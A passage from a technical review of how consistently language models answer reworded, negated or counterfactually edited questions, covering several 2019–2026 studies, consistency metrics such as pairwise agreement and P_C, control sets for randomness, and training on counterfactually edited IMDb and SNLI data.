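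The pattern of answers nevertheless suggests a fault in the model. GPT-5.4 answered that the premises do not settle the question for 24 of the 50 original questions, 38 of the double negations and, by subtraction, only 5 of the contrapositives. If the premises do not settle a question, they do not settle an equivalent one either. So unless the reformulations changed the meaning, the model contradicted itself in many families, whatever the right answers were. The questions may also have been faulty, so the score of 20% is a poor measure of how well GPT-5.4 reasons about quantifiers.

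The results table gives GPT-5.4 with reasoning on 95.4% for double negation, although by the same counts at least 38 of its 350 answers there were marked wrong. The columns for single reformulations therefore seem to measure whether an answer is consistent with the model's own answer to the original question, not whether it is correct.

### Rewriting the logic before the words

*LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily changing a word can change what follows from a sentence. "My car has four wheels" implies that the speaker owns a car. If a program replaces "car" with "vehicle" in the premise but not in the conclusion, the conclusion no longer follows, because the vehicle could be a quad bike. A model correctly changed its answer from "yes" to "unknown", but a test that treated the edit as a harmless synonym would have recorded a contradiction.

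One method stores each problem both in English and in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". A program applies one of 20 rules to the formulas, each of which provably leaves the right answer unchanged, and a language model translates the result back into English. For example, the premise that all social media applications have chat or video features becomes the statement that every application either is not a social media application or has chat or video features.

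In a second paper, *LGMT*, Zhou, Fang and Zheng (2026) report results on 3,091 pairs. The share of pairs with conflicting answers ranged from 20.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 29.4% for DeepSeek Reasoner, with GPT-5.2 at 26.8%. Reordering or repeating premises caused fewer conflicts (16.3%) than renaming (33.1%). Renaming might change TikTok to "a" and having chat features to "property Q". The logic stays the same, but the model can no longer use facts about TikTok, so some of these conflicts may occur because it relied on those facts in the original question.

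The logical guarantee covers the formulas but not their English translations. Zhou, Fang and Zheng's example of a contradiction may contain a translation error. Its premises imply that a large complex of geological structures lies southeast of Baku, and the model correctly answered that this is true. The reformulation should negate the statement twice, which would keep it true, but the printed English sentence appears to contain only one negation, which makes it false, as the model answered. The software can use a second model to compare each formula with its translation and catch such errors.

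### Paraphrases written by a language model

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions reworded as people usually reword them, without applying rules of logic. The questions came from two factual sets (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two mathematics sets (GSM8K and MATH-500). GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, following prompts such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a casual tone". Each paraphrase then had to pass three checks. A program discarded those that shared too many words with the original, GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the rest asked the same thing, and a smaller model trained on natural language inference checked that the original and the paraphrase entailed each other.

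The tested models always chose the most probable next word (deterministic decoding), so that random sampling would not produce differences. Faghih and colleagues report the share of questions whose result on the original wording differs from the most common result across the wordings, and the share of question sets with at least two different results.

| Dataset | GPT-4.1: result changed | GPT-4.1: sets in conflict | Qwen-3 1.7B: result changed | Qwen-3 1.7B: sets in conflict |
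|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 13.9 | 29.7 | 21.8 | 47.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 9.1 | 21.0 | 23.1 | 39.2 |
| GSM8K | 3.1 | 15.1 | 11.4 | 31.7 |
| MATH-500 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 11.9 | 21.5 |

Qwen-3 0.6B, the smallest model tested, had the highest figures in the study, with 23% of results changed and 47% of sets in conflict. Much of this inconsistency does not show up in average accuracy. Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both on the original wording and by majority vote across wordings, yet the result changed for 23.1% of questions.

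In the two factual datasets, declining to answer counts as a separate result, so a conflict can also be between declining and giving a right or wrong answer. Qwen-3 1.7B answered only 1.1% of the original SimpleQA questions correctly, so most of its conflicts there must be between answering wrongly and declining. In these conflicts, the model is inconsistent about when it declines but does not contradict itself about the facts.

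Five people checked about 1,250 of the paraphrase pairs. They agreed with the automatic filter on 98.0% of the TruthfulQA pairs but only 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs. GSM8K questions had 8.4 paraphrases on average. If 7.6% of the paraphrases were faulty, and the faults fell at random, nearly half of the questions would have at least one:

$$1 - 0.924^{8.4} \approx 0.49$$

A faulty paraphrase does not always change the answer, but when it does, the whole set is in conflict. GPT-4.1's 15.1% on GSM8K may therefore include many false alarms. The share of changed results is less affected, because one faulty paraphrase among eight will rarely change the majority answer.

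Faghih and colleagues also repeated the GSM8K test with GPT-5 as an additional judge of the paraphrases. They conclude that the strictness of the filter does not affect their findings. This holds for weak models such as Qwen-3 0.6B, whose share of changed results went from 17.7% to 18.8%. But the share fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. Faulty paraphrases may therefore account for a third to a half of the inconsistency first measured in these stronger models, though the stricter filter may also have lowered the figures by removing some valid but unusual wordings.

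Valid paraphrases can also differ in difficulty. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), paraphrases that led a model to wrong answers were slightly longer and had somewhat more complex grammar than those that did not.

### Changing the context instead of the question

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put a neutral sentence on the same topic before each question instead of paraphrasing it. For example, a sentence about tourists at an ancient castle precedes a problem about the number of visitors to Buckingham Palace. The added sentence must not support or rule out any answer, which is easier to check than whether two long questions mean the same thing. However, an irrelevant sentence can still distract a model.

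They collected 30 answers to each question with the added sentences and 30 without, and measured how much the distribution of answers shifted. Because the method compares distributions, ordinary variation between runs does not count as inconsistency. A model that guessed at random, with the same probabilities in both conditions, would score as consistent.

Wu and colleagues used these scores to predict which answers were correct. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems, a correct answer had a higher consistency score than a wrong one in about 92% of comparisons, versus 84% when they measured consistency across paraphrases. (A random score would give 50%.) On high-school statistics questions the figure was only 60%, partly because models often gave the same wrong answer under both conditions. The researchers tested 16 models on six datasets and ten more models on the statistics questions alone,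 where newer models tended to be more consistent.

### Telling faulty questions from model errors

In software engineering, *metamorphic testing* means checking a program by comparing its outputs on related inputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 such tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, and 18% failed. They read 967 of the failures and judged that 62% were real errors by the model. They sampled evenly across models, tasks and types of edit, so the share among all failures may differ.

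Faulty edits were the most common cause of false alarms. One edit meant to add a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. Other false alarms came from how the test compared answers. "Son" and "successor" both correctly describe how Charles II was related to Charles I, but the test counted a switch from one to the other as a conflict.

Rerunning a test does not expose a faulty edit, because the question is still faulty in every run. Cho and colleagues repeated the failed tests until each had run ten times. Among the false alarms caused by faulty edits, 46% failed all ten times, compared with 21% of the real errors, some of which occur only in some runs.

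People need to read some of the generated questions, including some that models failed. Suppose 2% of paraphrases are faulty and a model errs on another 2% that are sound. In a random sample, about 98% of the paraphrases would be sound. But if every faulty paraphrase changes the model's answer, half of the reported failures are false alarms.

Automatic filters can reduce the number of faulty questions beforehand. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) had two models separately judge each paraphrase on its meaning, constraints, English and whether the wording had really changed, and excluded it if either model objected on any point. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) checked that each negated question was grammatical and unambiguous and that "not" applied to the intended part of the sentence. Neither used the tested models' answers to decide which questions to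 keep, which matters because keeping the questions that models fail would select for faulty ones.

A control set shows how much answers vary for reasons other than the change being tested. The simplest control is to repeat the original question. If answers to the same wording differ as much as answers to different wordings, the rewording is not the cause. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on H5N1* (2026) asked 15 questions about bird flu 30 times each, in the original wording and in five rephrased forms. Paraphrases can serve as the control when the test is about a logical relation. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) checked whether models' answers to "true" and "false" versions of a question were compatible. For every model, the discrepancy was larger than the difference between matched paraphrases, so sensitivity to wording alone did not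 explain it.

### The strongest current models

The models in these studies are no longer the strongest, and none of the studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 on reworded questions. Results for somewhat older models depend heavily on the test. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave highly consistent answers about bird flu, while GPT-5.2 gave contradictory answers to more than a quarter of the formal logic pairs. Unclear questions may explain some failures on negation. *Not What You Meant* (2026) told models which of four formal meanings of "not" to use, and both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 then scored 100% on its main test.

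The closest evidence on newer models comes from repeated grading without any rewording. *Into the Unknown* (2026) had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grade the same research submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of the submissions the same overall grade all four times, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. A test of rewording on a task like this would need repeated runs as a control, because otherwise much of this ordinary variation would look like an effect of the wording.

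## Scoring consistency

Published consistency scores measure different things, so the same answers can score well on one and badly on another. Suppose someone asks a model for the capitals of five countries, wording each question three ways, and then asks whether some other city is the capital. The answers below are invented.

| Country (capital) | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Follow-up question | Answer |
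|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (Tokyo) | Tokyo | Tokyo | Tokyo | Is Osaka the capital? | No |
| Australia (Canberra) | Canberra | Canberra | Sydney | Is Sydney the capital? | No |
| Canada (Ottawa) | Ottawa | Toronto | Ottawa | Is Toronto the capital? | Yes |
| Turkey (Ankara) | Istanbul | Ankara | Ankara | Is Istanbul the capital? | Yes |
| Brazil (Brasília) | Rio | Rio | Rio | Is Rio the capital? | No |

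### Four scores for the same answers

The *all-correct score* is the share of questions that the model gets right in every wording. Let c be 1 when the answer to question i in wording j is correct, and 0 when it is not. For N questions and n wordings,

$$\text{all-correct score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{n} c_{ij}$$

Only Japan qualifies, so the model scores 20%. Contrast consistency is the same score applied to a seed example and its edits.

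*Pairwise agreement* ignores correctness and compares the answers y with each other. With n wordings there are n(n−1)/2 pairs to compare for each question:

$$\text{pairwise agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j<k}\mathbb{1}[y_{ij}=y_{ik}]$$

Three wordings make three pairs. All three pairs agree for Japan and Brazil, and one of three agrees for each of the other countries, which gives 60%. The two scores can also differ widely for real models. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT-large had a pairwise consistency of 61.1% and an all-correct score of 29.5%.

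A third score is the *spread* of average accuracy, meaning accuracy on the best wording minus accuracy on the worst. The invented model gets three of five capitals right in every wording, so its spread is zero, even though its answer changes for three of the five countries, because the changes cancel out in the averages. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, report a spread of this kind for several models. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy differed by only 0.44 points between the best and worst of three styles of paraphrase, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. That is reassuring for anyone who only needs the average, but it doesn't measure how many individual answers changed.

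The last score applies to implied questions. Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman (2023), in *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency*, treat each question and answer as a statement, and list the pairs in which one statement p implies another statement q. A model violates an implication when it accepts p and rejects q:

$$\text{violation ratio} = \frac{\text{implications where the model accepts } p \text{ and rejects } q}{\text{all implications } p \rightarrow q}$$

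They report consistency as one minus this ratio. In the table, each correct capital implies that the city in the follow-up question is not the capital. In its answers to wording 1, the model violates this implication only for Canada, where it names Ottawa and then accepts Toronto. The ratio is one in five, or 20%.

The violation rate depends on which cases are in the denominator. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) distinguishes a global violation rate from a conditional one, which counts only the cases where the model accepts p. The conditional rate would be one in three here, because the model named the right capital for only three countries. A model that rarely accepts p can have a low global rate just because the test rarely applies to it.

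Neither rate includes the contradiction about Brazil. The model answers that Rio is the capital and then that it is not, but the listed implication starts from "the capital is Brasília", an answer the model never gave. A tester would have to base the follow-up question on the model's own answer to catch this. The two answers about Turkey, by contrast, are both wrong but consistent with each other.

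Tascon-Morales and colleagues also show that a consistency score can easily rise even as answers become less accurate. They took the yes/no answers of the image model LXMERT, found the pairs that contradicted each other, and reversed the second answer in each pair. Consistency rose from 76.2% to 87.6%, but accuracy fell from 75.1% to 65.8%. When the second answer had been right, reversing it removed the contradiction but left both answers wrong.

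### How accuracy and set size limit a set score

An all-correct score depends heavily on accuracy. Suppose a model gets a share a of the original examples right and a share b of the edited ones, with one edit per original. It cannot get both right more often than it gets either one right, so the joint score J is at most the smaller of a and b. The lowest value occurs when the errors never fall on the same pair. They then spoil (1 − a) + (1 − b) of the pairs and leave a + b − 1. Therefore

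$$\max(0,\; a+b-1) \;\le\; J \;\le\; \min(a,b)$$

If errors on the two members of a pair are independent, the joint score J is the product of the accuracies on each member, a × b. A method that raises both accuracies from 80% to 90% would then raise J from 64% to 81%, even though the errors remain independent.

The next table applies these formulas to four datasets for which Gardner and colleagues wrote one edit per original. The two accuracies and the last column are their published scores. The three columns in between are calculated from the formulas and do not appear in their paper.

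| Dataset | Original | Edited | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible | Published consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM | 90.3 | 85.7 | 76.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| IMDb | 93.8 | 84.2 | 78.0 | 79.0 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| UD English (parsing) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 10.7 | 29.8 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| MC-TACO | 38.0 | 14.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Parsing is the clearest case. The parser's joint score was much lower than independent errors would predict, and not far above the lowest possible score. When there are two possible answers, a model that gives the same answer to both members of a pair gets exactly one right, so a joint score near the minimum means that the model tends to repeat its answer. The parser got exactly one member right in 76% of pairs (a + b − 2J), compared with 51% if its errors had been independent.

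Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser is "almost always unable to change its attachment", which seems slightly too strong given its scores. Out of 150 pairs, the scores correspond to 97 correct originals, 69 correct edits and 26 pairs with both correct. The parser therefore got exactly one member right in 114 pairs and neither right in 10. If it always chose between the two plausible words, it changed its choice in the 36 pairs where it got both or neither right, about a quarter of the total, and 26 of those changes were correct.

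On IMDb, the published score is below the lowest possible score by about one review in 488, which cannot happen if all three figures come from the same reviews. The accuracy on originals may come from a somewhat different or larger sample, and the same may be true for other datasets, so these calculations are approximate. The parsing figures are more reliable because the paper states that the 64.7% refers to the original versions of the edited sentences. In any case, we can learn little from the IMDb score about how the errors are related, because the lowest possible score and the score expected if errors were independent are only one point apart.

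Larger sets push the score down further. A model that gets 90% of examples right, with independent errors, passes 81% of pairs, 59% of sets of five and 35% of sets of ten. The image dataset NLVR2 has about 2.1 edits per set. With 76.4% accuracy on originals and 61.1% on edits, independent errors would give roughly

$$0.764 \times 0.611^{2.1} \approx 0.27$$

The published score of 30.1% is about what those accuracies predict if errors are independent, even though it looks very low. The match doesn't prove independence, because two effects may have cancelled out. Some sets are harder than others, which raises the joint score, while repeating an answer lowers it.

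For BoolQ, by contrast, the published score of 59.0% is well above the roughly 17% that the same calculation gives with 4.8 edits per set. Some of that gap could come from unequal set sizes, because small sets are much easier to pass and the calculation uses only the average size. The rest would mean that errors concentrate in certain sets. The raw scores don't show that the BoolQ model was twice as consistent as the NLVR2 model, and neither score can be compared with one from a test that uses pairs.

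### How much error comes from wording

When a model gets 80% of questions right, the other 20% may be questions it cannot answer, or questions it could have answered in another wording. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, separate these cases. For each problem, let θ be the share of wordings that the model gets right. Their score, P_C, is the probability that two wordings of the same problem are both right or both wrong:

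$$P_C = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2 + (1-\theta)^2] = 1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]$$

The symbol E means the average over problems. They then divide the total variance in correctness, which is A(1 − A) for a model with accuracy A, into a part due to wording and a part due to differences between problems:

$$A(1-A) = \mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)] + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Two models can both have 80% accuracy on a set of problems with five wordings each but differ in consistency. The first gets every wording right for four-fifths of the problems and every wording wrong for the rest, so P_C is 1 and wording explains none of the variance. The second gets four of the five wordings right for every problem, so P_C is 0.68 and wording explains all of the variance. Rewording the problems would not help the first model, but the second can evidently solve every problem in some form.

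For the capitals, θ is 2/3 for three countries, 0 for Brazil and 1 for Japan. P_C is 0.73, and wording explains 56% of the variance. P_C is higher than the pairwise agreement of 0.60 because its formula also pairs each wording with itself. This makes P_C overstate consistency when there are few wordings, but the effect is smaller with the seven or eight wordings per problem that Srikanth and colleagues used.

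The dataset contains 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems. In one problem, a woman is bowling, and the model must decide whether the news that her ball "falls in the gutter first" makes a strike more or less likely. RoBERTa, the most accurate model on the paraphrases, scored between 77.9% and 87.8% on the four parts of the dataset, with P_C between 0.86 and 0.92. By the formulas above, wording accounts for roughly 37% to 45% of the variance in whether its answers are correct.

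P_C has to be read alongside accuracy. On the part about social norms, a small version of GPT-3 had a P_C of 0.91, almost the same as RoBERTa's 0.92, but its accuracy was only 53%, when guessing gives about 50%. Training can also lower P_C while the model improves. RoBERTa models fine-tuned on 5% of the examples or less were highly consistent because they gave the same answer to every problem. When fine-tuned on more examples, they began to distinguish between problems, and their consistency fell.

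RoBERTa was more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human ones in three of the four parts, probably because the machine-written ones stayed closer to the original text. Spurious correlations don't explain all of the inconsistency. Srikanth and colleagues trained a second model on only the new piece of information, without the situation it bears on, and selected the problems it got wrong. These problems are unlikely to contain a clue that gives away the label, but the full model's P_C on them was only 0.84 to 0.94.

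### Should wrong answers be consistent?

Pairwise agreement and P_C both give a model a higher score when it repeats the same wrong answer. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024), in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, object to this and propose that a model should be consistent when it is right and inconsistent when it is wrong. They reason that a model that has learned a fact puts most of its probability on one answer, while a model that hasn't should spread its probability over many, so its answers will vary.

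Each of a model's answers was turned into 20 multiple-choice questions, whose options were the model's own answer, three distractors and "unsure". An answer's consistency score is the share of the 20 in which the model picks that answer again. Scores were averaged separately for right and wrong answers. The original questions included 3,000 that the models could have learned to answer from Wikipedia and 3,000 about future events and invented people, which no model could answer.

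Most models were more consistent when right than when wrong, which is the pattern Zheng and colleagues want. But across 26 models, those that were more consistent on right answers were also more consistent on wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.78 when the prompt contained four worked examples. Larger models repeated their wrong answers more than smaller ones did. Elazar and colleagues had found a milder version of the desired pattern in BERT-large, whose pairwise agreement was 65.2% for facts it got right in at least one wording and 48.1% for facts it never got right.

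The proposal is attractive in practice because, if wrong answers vary, a user who doesn't know the truth can ask a question several times and distrust answers that change. The user can't detect a falsehood this way if the model repeats it each time.

The proposal is less convincing as a definition of good behaviour. Someone who asks only once gets a false answer whether or not the model's wrong answers vary, and a model that doesn't know would do better to decline. For questions with no available answer, Zheng and colleagues' combined score gives credit both for declining and for varying between wrong answers, although only declining is informative to someone who asks once. The proposal also fits ignorance better than misconception. A model that has learned a common error from its training text will have concentrated its probability on that error, and making its answers vary would only hide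 where the fault lies. Varied wrong answers would also be a poor training target, because a developer who knows which answers are wrong can train on the right ones instead.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) take the opposite position in *JudgeSense*, a study of models that grade other models' output. Their metric gives a perfect score to a grader that gives the same wrong answers under both wordings, because they want to measure stability separately from correctness. Reporting accuracy alongside agreement keeps the two separate and still reveals the errors that persist across wordings, which worry Zheng and colleagues.

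### Separating randomness from wording effects

Testers need to repeat the unchanged prompt as a control even when they set a model's randomness to zero, because companies that host models do not guarantee exactly repeatable output.

Bellibatlu and colleagues had 25 models judge 880 items four times each, twice with each of two wordings of the instruction. They then subtracted the agreement between answers to identical prompts from the agreement between answers to different wordings. A negative result means that rewording the instruction changes more answers than repeating it does.

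| Model | Agreement across wordings | Agreement on identical prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.668 | 1.000 | −0.332 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.616 | 0.670 | −0.054 |

Llama always gave the same rating when the prompt was the same, so all of its disagreement came from the rewording. DeepSeek changed a third of its ratings with no rewording, so the similar figures in the first column don't show that the models are about equally sensitive to wording.

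Randomness can hide the effect of wording, so these results don't show that DeepSeek is barely affected by it. Suppose a model says yes 90% of the time in one wording and 10% of the time in another. It agrees with itself 82% of the time on identical prompts and 18% across wordings, a difference of 64 percentage points. If more randomness moves those probabilities to 60% and 40%, changing the wording still reverses the more likely answer, but the agreement rates become 52% and 48%, a difference of only 4 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues saw this in a pilot, where a wrong setting added enough randomness to hide the whole effect. They therefore draw no conclusion when agreement on identical prompts is below 0.90, as it was for DeepSeek.

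Among the results that met this criterion, rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 points on coherence, 5.7 on factual accuracy, 4.5 on choosing the better response and 3.4 on choosing the more relevant passage. Only the drops for coherence and factual accuracy were clearly larger than 2 points, the study's minimum for an important effect, after accounting for the similarity of models from the same company.

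Raw agreement can also be high by chance. A model that says yes at random 90% of the time agrees with itself on 82% of yes/no questions without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For the random model, both are 0.82, so kappa is 0.

The amount of randomness varies widely between tests. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examined models that score a robot's progress from images. Their scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 over ten identical calls and 0.52 across paraphrases, so wording caused most of the variation. Romanou and colleagues divided the variance in correctness much as Srikanth and colleagues did, and attributed up to half of it to changes such as typos, added characters and paraphrases. But they ran each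 prompt only once, so this estimate includes any randomness, and they describe it as an upper bound.

Tests of any specific change need paraphrases as a control, just as tests of logical relations do. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the 14.9% is not evidence of gender bias on its own. When they reanalysed an earlier medical study against paraphrases that altered a similar number of words, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect of gender or style. The method can still detect real bias, since it found a clear effect of gender when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

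Repeating prompts does not remove the uncertainty that comes from having few questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this data noise and distinguishes it from prediction noise, which is the variation in a model's answers to the same question. BoolQ has only 70 contrast sets, so its score of 59.0% has a standard error of about 6 points, and a gain of 5 points after training could easily be chance if the two models were tested on different sets. The paper recommends comparing models question by question on the same test, which can detect much smaller differences because both models get the same easy and hard questions.

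## Training on counterfactual edits

Edited examples can be added to the training set so that the model learns from both the original and edited versions. Kaushik and colleagues did this in 2019 with film reviews and with inference pairs from SNLI. Two papers followed in 2020, one on when edits are worth collecting and the other on whether the same number of ordinary examples would have worked as well. The models in these studies are now old and small, but the same checks apply to any claim that training on edits made a model more consistent.

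### Asking people to change the label

Kaushik and colleagues drew 2,500 film reviews from IMDb, half of them positive, after leaving out the longest fifth. They hired editors through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each editor received a review with its label and had to rewrite it so that the opposite label applied, the text stayed coherent, and nothing changed unnecessarily. Two people edited each review. The researchers read every result, rejected about 2%, and kept one edited version per review. This gave them 1,707 original reviews for training and 488 for testing, each with its edit.

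The instruction to change only what was necessary left editors a lot of freedom. Some replaced adjectives. Others changed a rating from 3 stars to 8, put sarcastic quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic", or wrote that an underground world "is supposed to be fantastic" where the original had called it fantastic. When two editors revised the same review, both changed only about a quarter of the places that at least one of them changed.

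Workers edited each SNLI pair to fit each of the two other labels, once by rewriting the hypothesis and once by rewriting the premise, which gave four edits per pair. For example, "Students are indoors" follows from a premise about students inside a lecture hall, and "Students are on the soccer field" contradicts it. Three other workers checked each label, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. Some of the remaining labels are doubtful. One edited premise, in which a woman reads something about scissors, is labeled a contradiction of "A woman uses a tool", although she could be doing both. The final training set has 1,666 original pairs and 6,664 edits, about 8,300 pairs in all.

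The workers earned $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per verification, and the whole collection cost $10,778. In pilot studies, workers took about five minutes to revise a review and four to revise an SNLI sentence.

### Why edits should break spurious correlations

Reviews of horror films in the IMDb data tend to be negative, so a model can learn to treat the word "horror" as a bad sign. Kaushik and colleagues found it among the most negative words in a simple linear classifier, with "romantic" among the most positive. Both words describe a genre and express no opinion. An editor who turns a bad review of a horror film into a good one leaves "horror" in place, so the combined training set contains the word once with each label. Suppose n₊ positive and n₋ negative original reviews contain it. Their edits add n₋ positive and n₊ negative reviews, and

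$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{"horror"}) = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{2(n_+ + n_-)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The same is true of every word editors never change, including words no researcher thought to look for, but not of words editors add or remove.

To see how much a model could learn from such words, Kaushik and colleagues deleted the parts that editors had changed and trained on what was left. By construction, the remaining text fits either label. Three simpler models still classified 58% to 60% of the original reviews correctly, but BERT did no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

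Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use a small linear model to explain why a classifier would rely on an irrelevant feature at all. A feature x₁ determines the label, a feature x₂ does not, and the two share a common cause. If the classifier observes x₁ exactly, it gives x₂ no weight. But a classifier that reads reviews has only an imperfect measure of the writer's opinion. Add measurement error with variance s to x₁ and set every other constant in the model to 1, and the weights become

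$$\beta_1 = \frac{3}{3+2s}, \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{s}{3+2s}$$

Without measurement error, the weights on x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0, and with s = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2. As the error grows, the classifier relies more on x₂, the irrelevant feature. An edit changes x₁ and the label but leaves x₂ the same, so x₂ stops predicting the label and no longer helps the classifier.

Kaushik and colleagues call the step from this model to real text speculative, but they tested it. Before training, they substituted random words for either all the words that editors had changed or the words that editors had left alone. Replacing the changed words lowered a linear classifier's accuracy by 28.7 points on reviews from Yelp, a site where customers rate businesses, while replacing the unchanged words raised it by 1.5 points. With BERT, the same replacements lowered accuracy by 31.4 and 13.6 points. The editors seem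 to have found most of the words that matter.

In the SNLI training set that includes edits, each original hypothesis appears with three premises and three different labels, so a model cannot infer the label from the hypothesis alone. A classifier given only the hypotheses scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs and 44.0% after training on the 8,300 pairs that included edits.

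### Results on original and edited examples

Kaushik and colleagues trained several models on the reviews, including BERT and a Bi-LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads text in both directions. The Bi-LSTM had no pretraining.

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original test | Bi-LSTM, edited test | BERT, original test | BERT, edited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
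| 1,700 edited | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 of each | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

After training on original reviews, the Bi-LSTM fell from 79.3% on the original test to 55.7% on the edited one, not much better than guessing. After training on both kinds it scored 81.7% and 92.0%. (The first figure is from the paper's text, and its results table has 81.5%.)

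Adding the edits also doubled the number of training reviews, which could have helped by itself. The row for 3,400 original reviews is a *size-matched control*, a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples. The extra ordinary reviews raised the Bi-LSTM's score on edited reviews by only 3.9 points, and even with 19,000 ordinary reviews it reached only 68.0%. The improvement on this test therefore clearly came from the edits.

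These are separate accuracies, and the paper does not give contrast consistency. If both accuracies come from the same 488 reviews, the previous section's bounds on joint scores give a range for it. The control Bi-LSTM got both versions right for at most 59.6% of reviews. With edits in the training set, the share was at least 73.5% (81.5 + 92.0 − 100), so the Bi-LSTM became more consistent on edits of this sort. For BERT, the possible ranges overlap (76.3% to 86.1% for the control and 83.6% to 88.5% with edits), so we can't tell from the published figures whether it became more consistent.

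For inference, they fine-tuned BERT on different sets of SNLI pairs.

| Training pairs | Original test | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses | All edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 | 49.6 |
| 8,300 including edits | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 | 67.1 |
| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 | 55.4 |
| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 | 64.3 |

Training on 8,300 examples that included edits gave a higher score on the edited pairs than training on 500,000 without them. The control matters more here than it did for reviews, because about a third of the gain came from simply having more data. Adding edits to the 1,670 original pairs raised the score on edited pairs by 17.5 points, while adding the same number of ordinary pairs raised it by 5.8. The model trained on edits also scored 4.3 points below the control on ordinary SNLI pairs.

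Most of the remaining advantage is on edited premises, where training on edits gained 20 points over the control. On edited hypotheses it gained only 3.5, and the model trained on 500,000 ordinary pairs did better still. Edited premises expose models that rely on the hypothesis alone, so these results are good evidence that the edits weakened that shortcut, but much weaker evidence that BERT had learned to notice small changes in general.

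### Training and test edits from the same process

The same pool of workers, following the same instructions, edited both the training and the test examples. A model could therefore do well on the edited test examples partly by learning how these workers edit.

The review results suggest that the edits had a style a classifier could learn. A linear classifier trained only on edited reviews scored 91.2% on edited reviews and 58.3% on original ones. When trained on the same number of original reviews, it scored only 80.0% on the original test set, so edited reviews seem easier to classify for a model trained on their style. Editors often inserted plain words like "bad" when they made a review negative, and "great" or "best" when they made it positive.

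Kaushik and colleagues considered the related risk that a model might recognise which examples were edited and treat them differently. The word "horror" is associated with negative reviews in the originals and positive reviews in the edits, so a model that can tell the two apart could still rely on the word by reversing what it predicts for edited text. They trained BERT to distinguish original from edited reviews, and it was right 77.3% of the time. On the SNLI edits, it did about as well as always choosing the more common answer, so the risk applies mainly to reviews.

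An *out-of-distribution test*, which uses examples from a different source than the training data, avoids both problems. Kaushik and colleagues tested the review models on Amazon product reviews, Twitter posts and Yelp reviews. BERT trained with edits scored 85.1% on Amazon, 82.9% on Twitter and 89.4% on Yelp, compared with 80.0%, 79.3% and 85.3% for its size-matched control. Nearly all the other models showed the same pattern. In their follow-up, they balanced the test sets so that half the examples were positive, and BERT still gained 3.3 points on Amazon, 10.2 on Twitter and 2.3 on Yelp.

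For sentiment, the benefit extended to unedited text. This makes sense if the edits taught the models to ignore film genres, which don't help classify a review of a kitchen appliance. However, these results only measure accuracy. None of the outside test sets contains pairs of related examples, so they can't show whether a model contradicts itself less.

### When edits are worth their price

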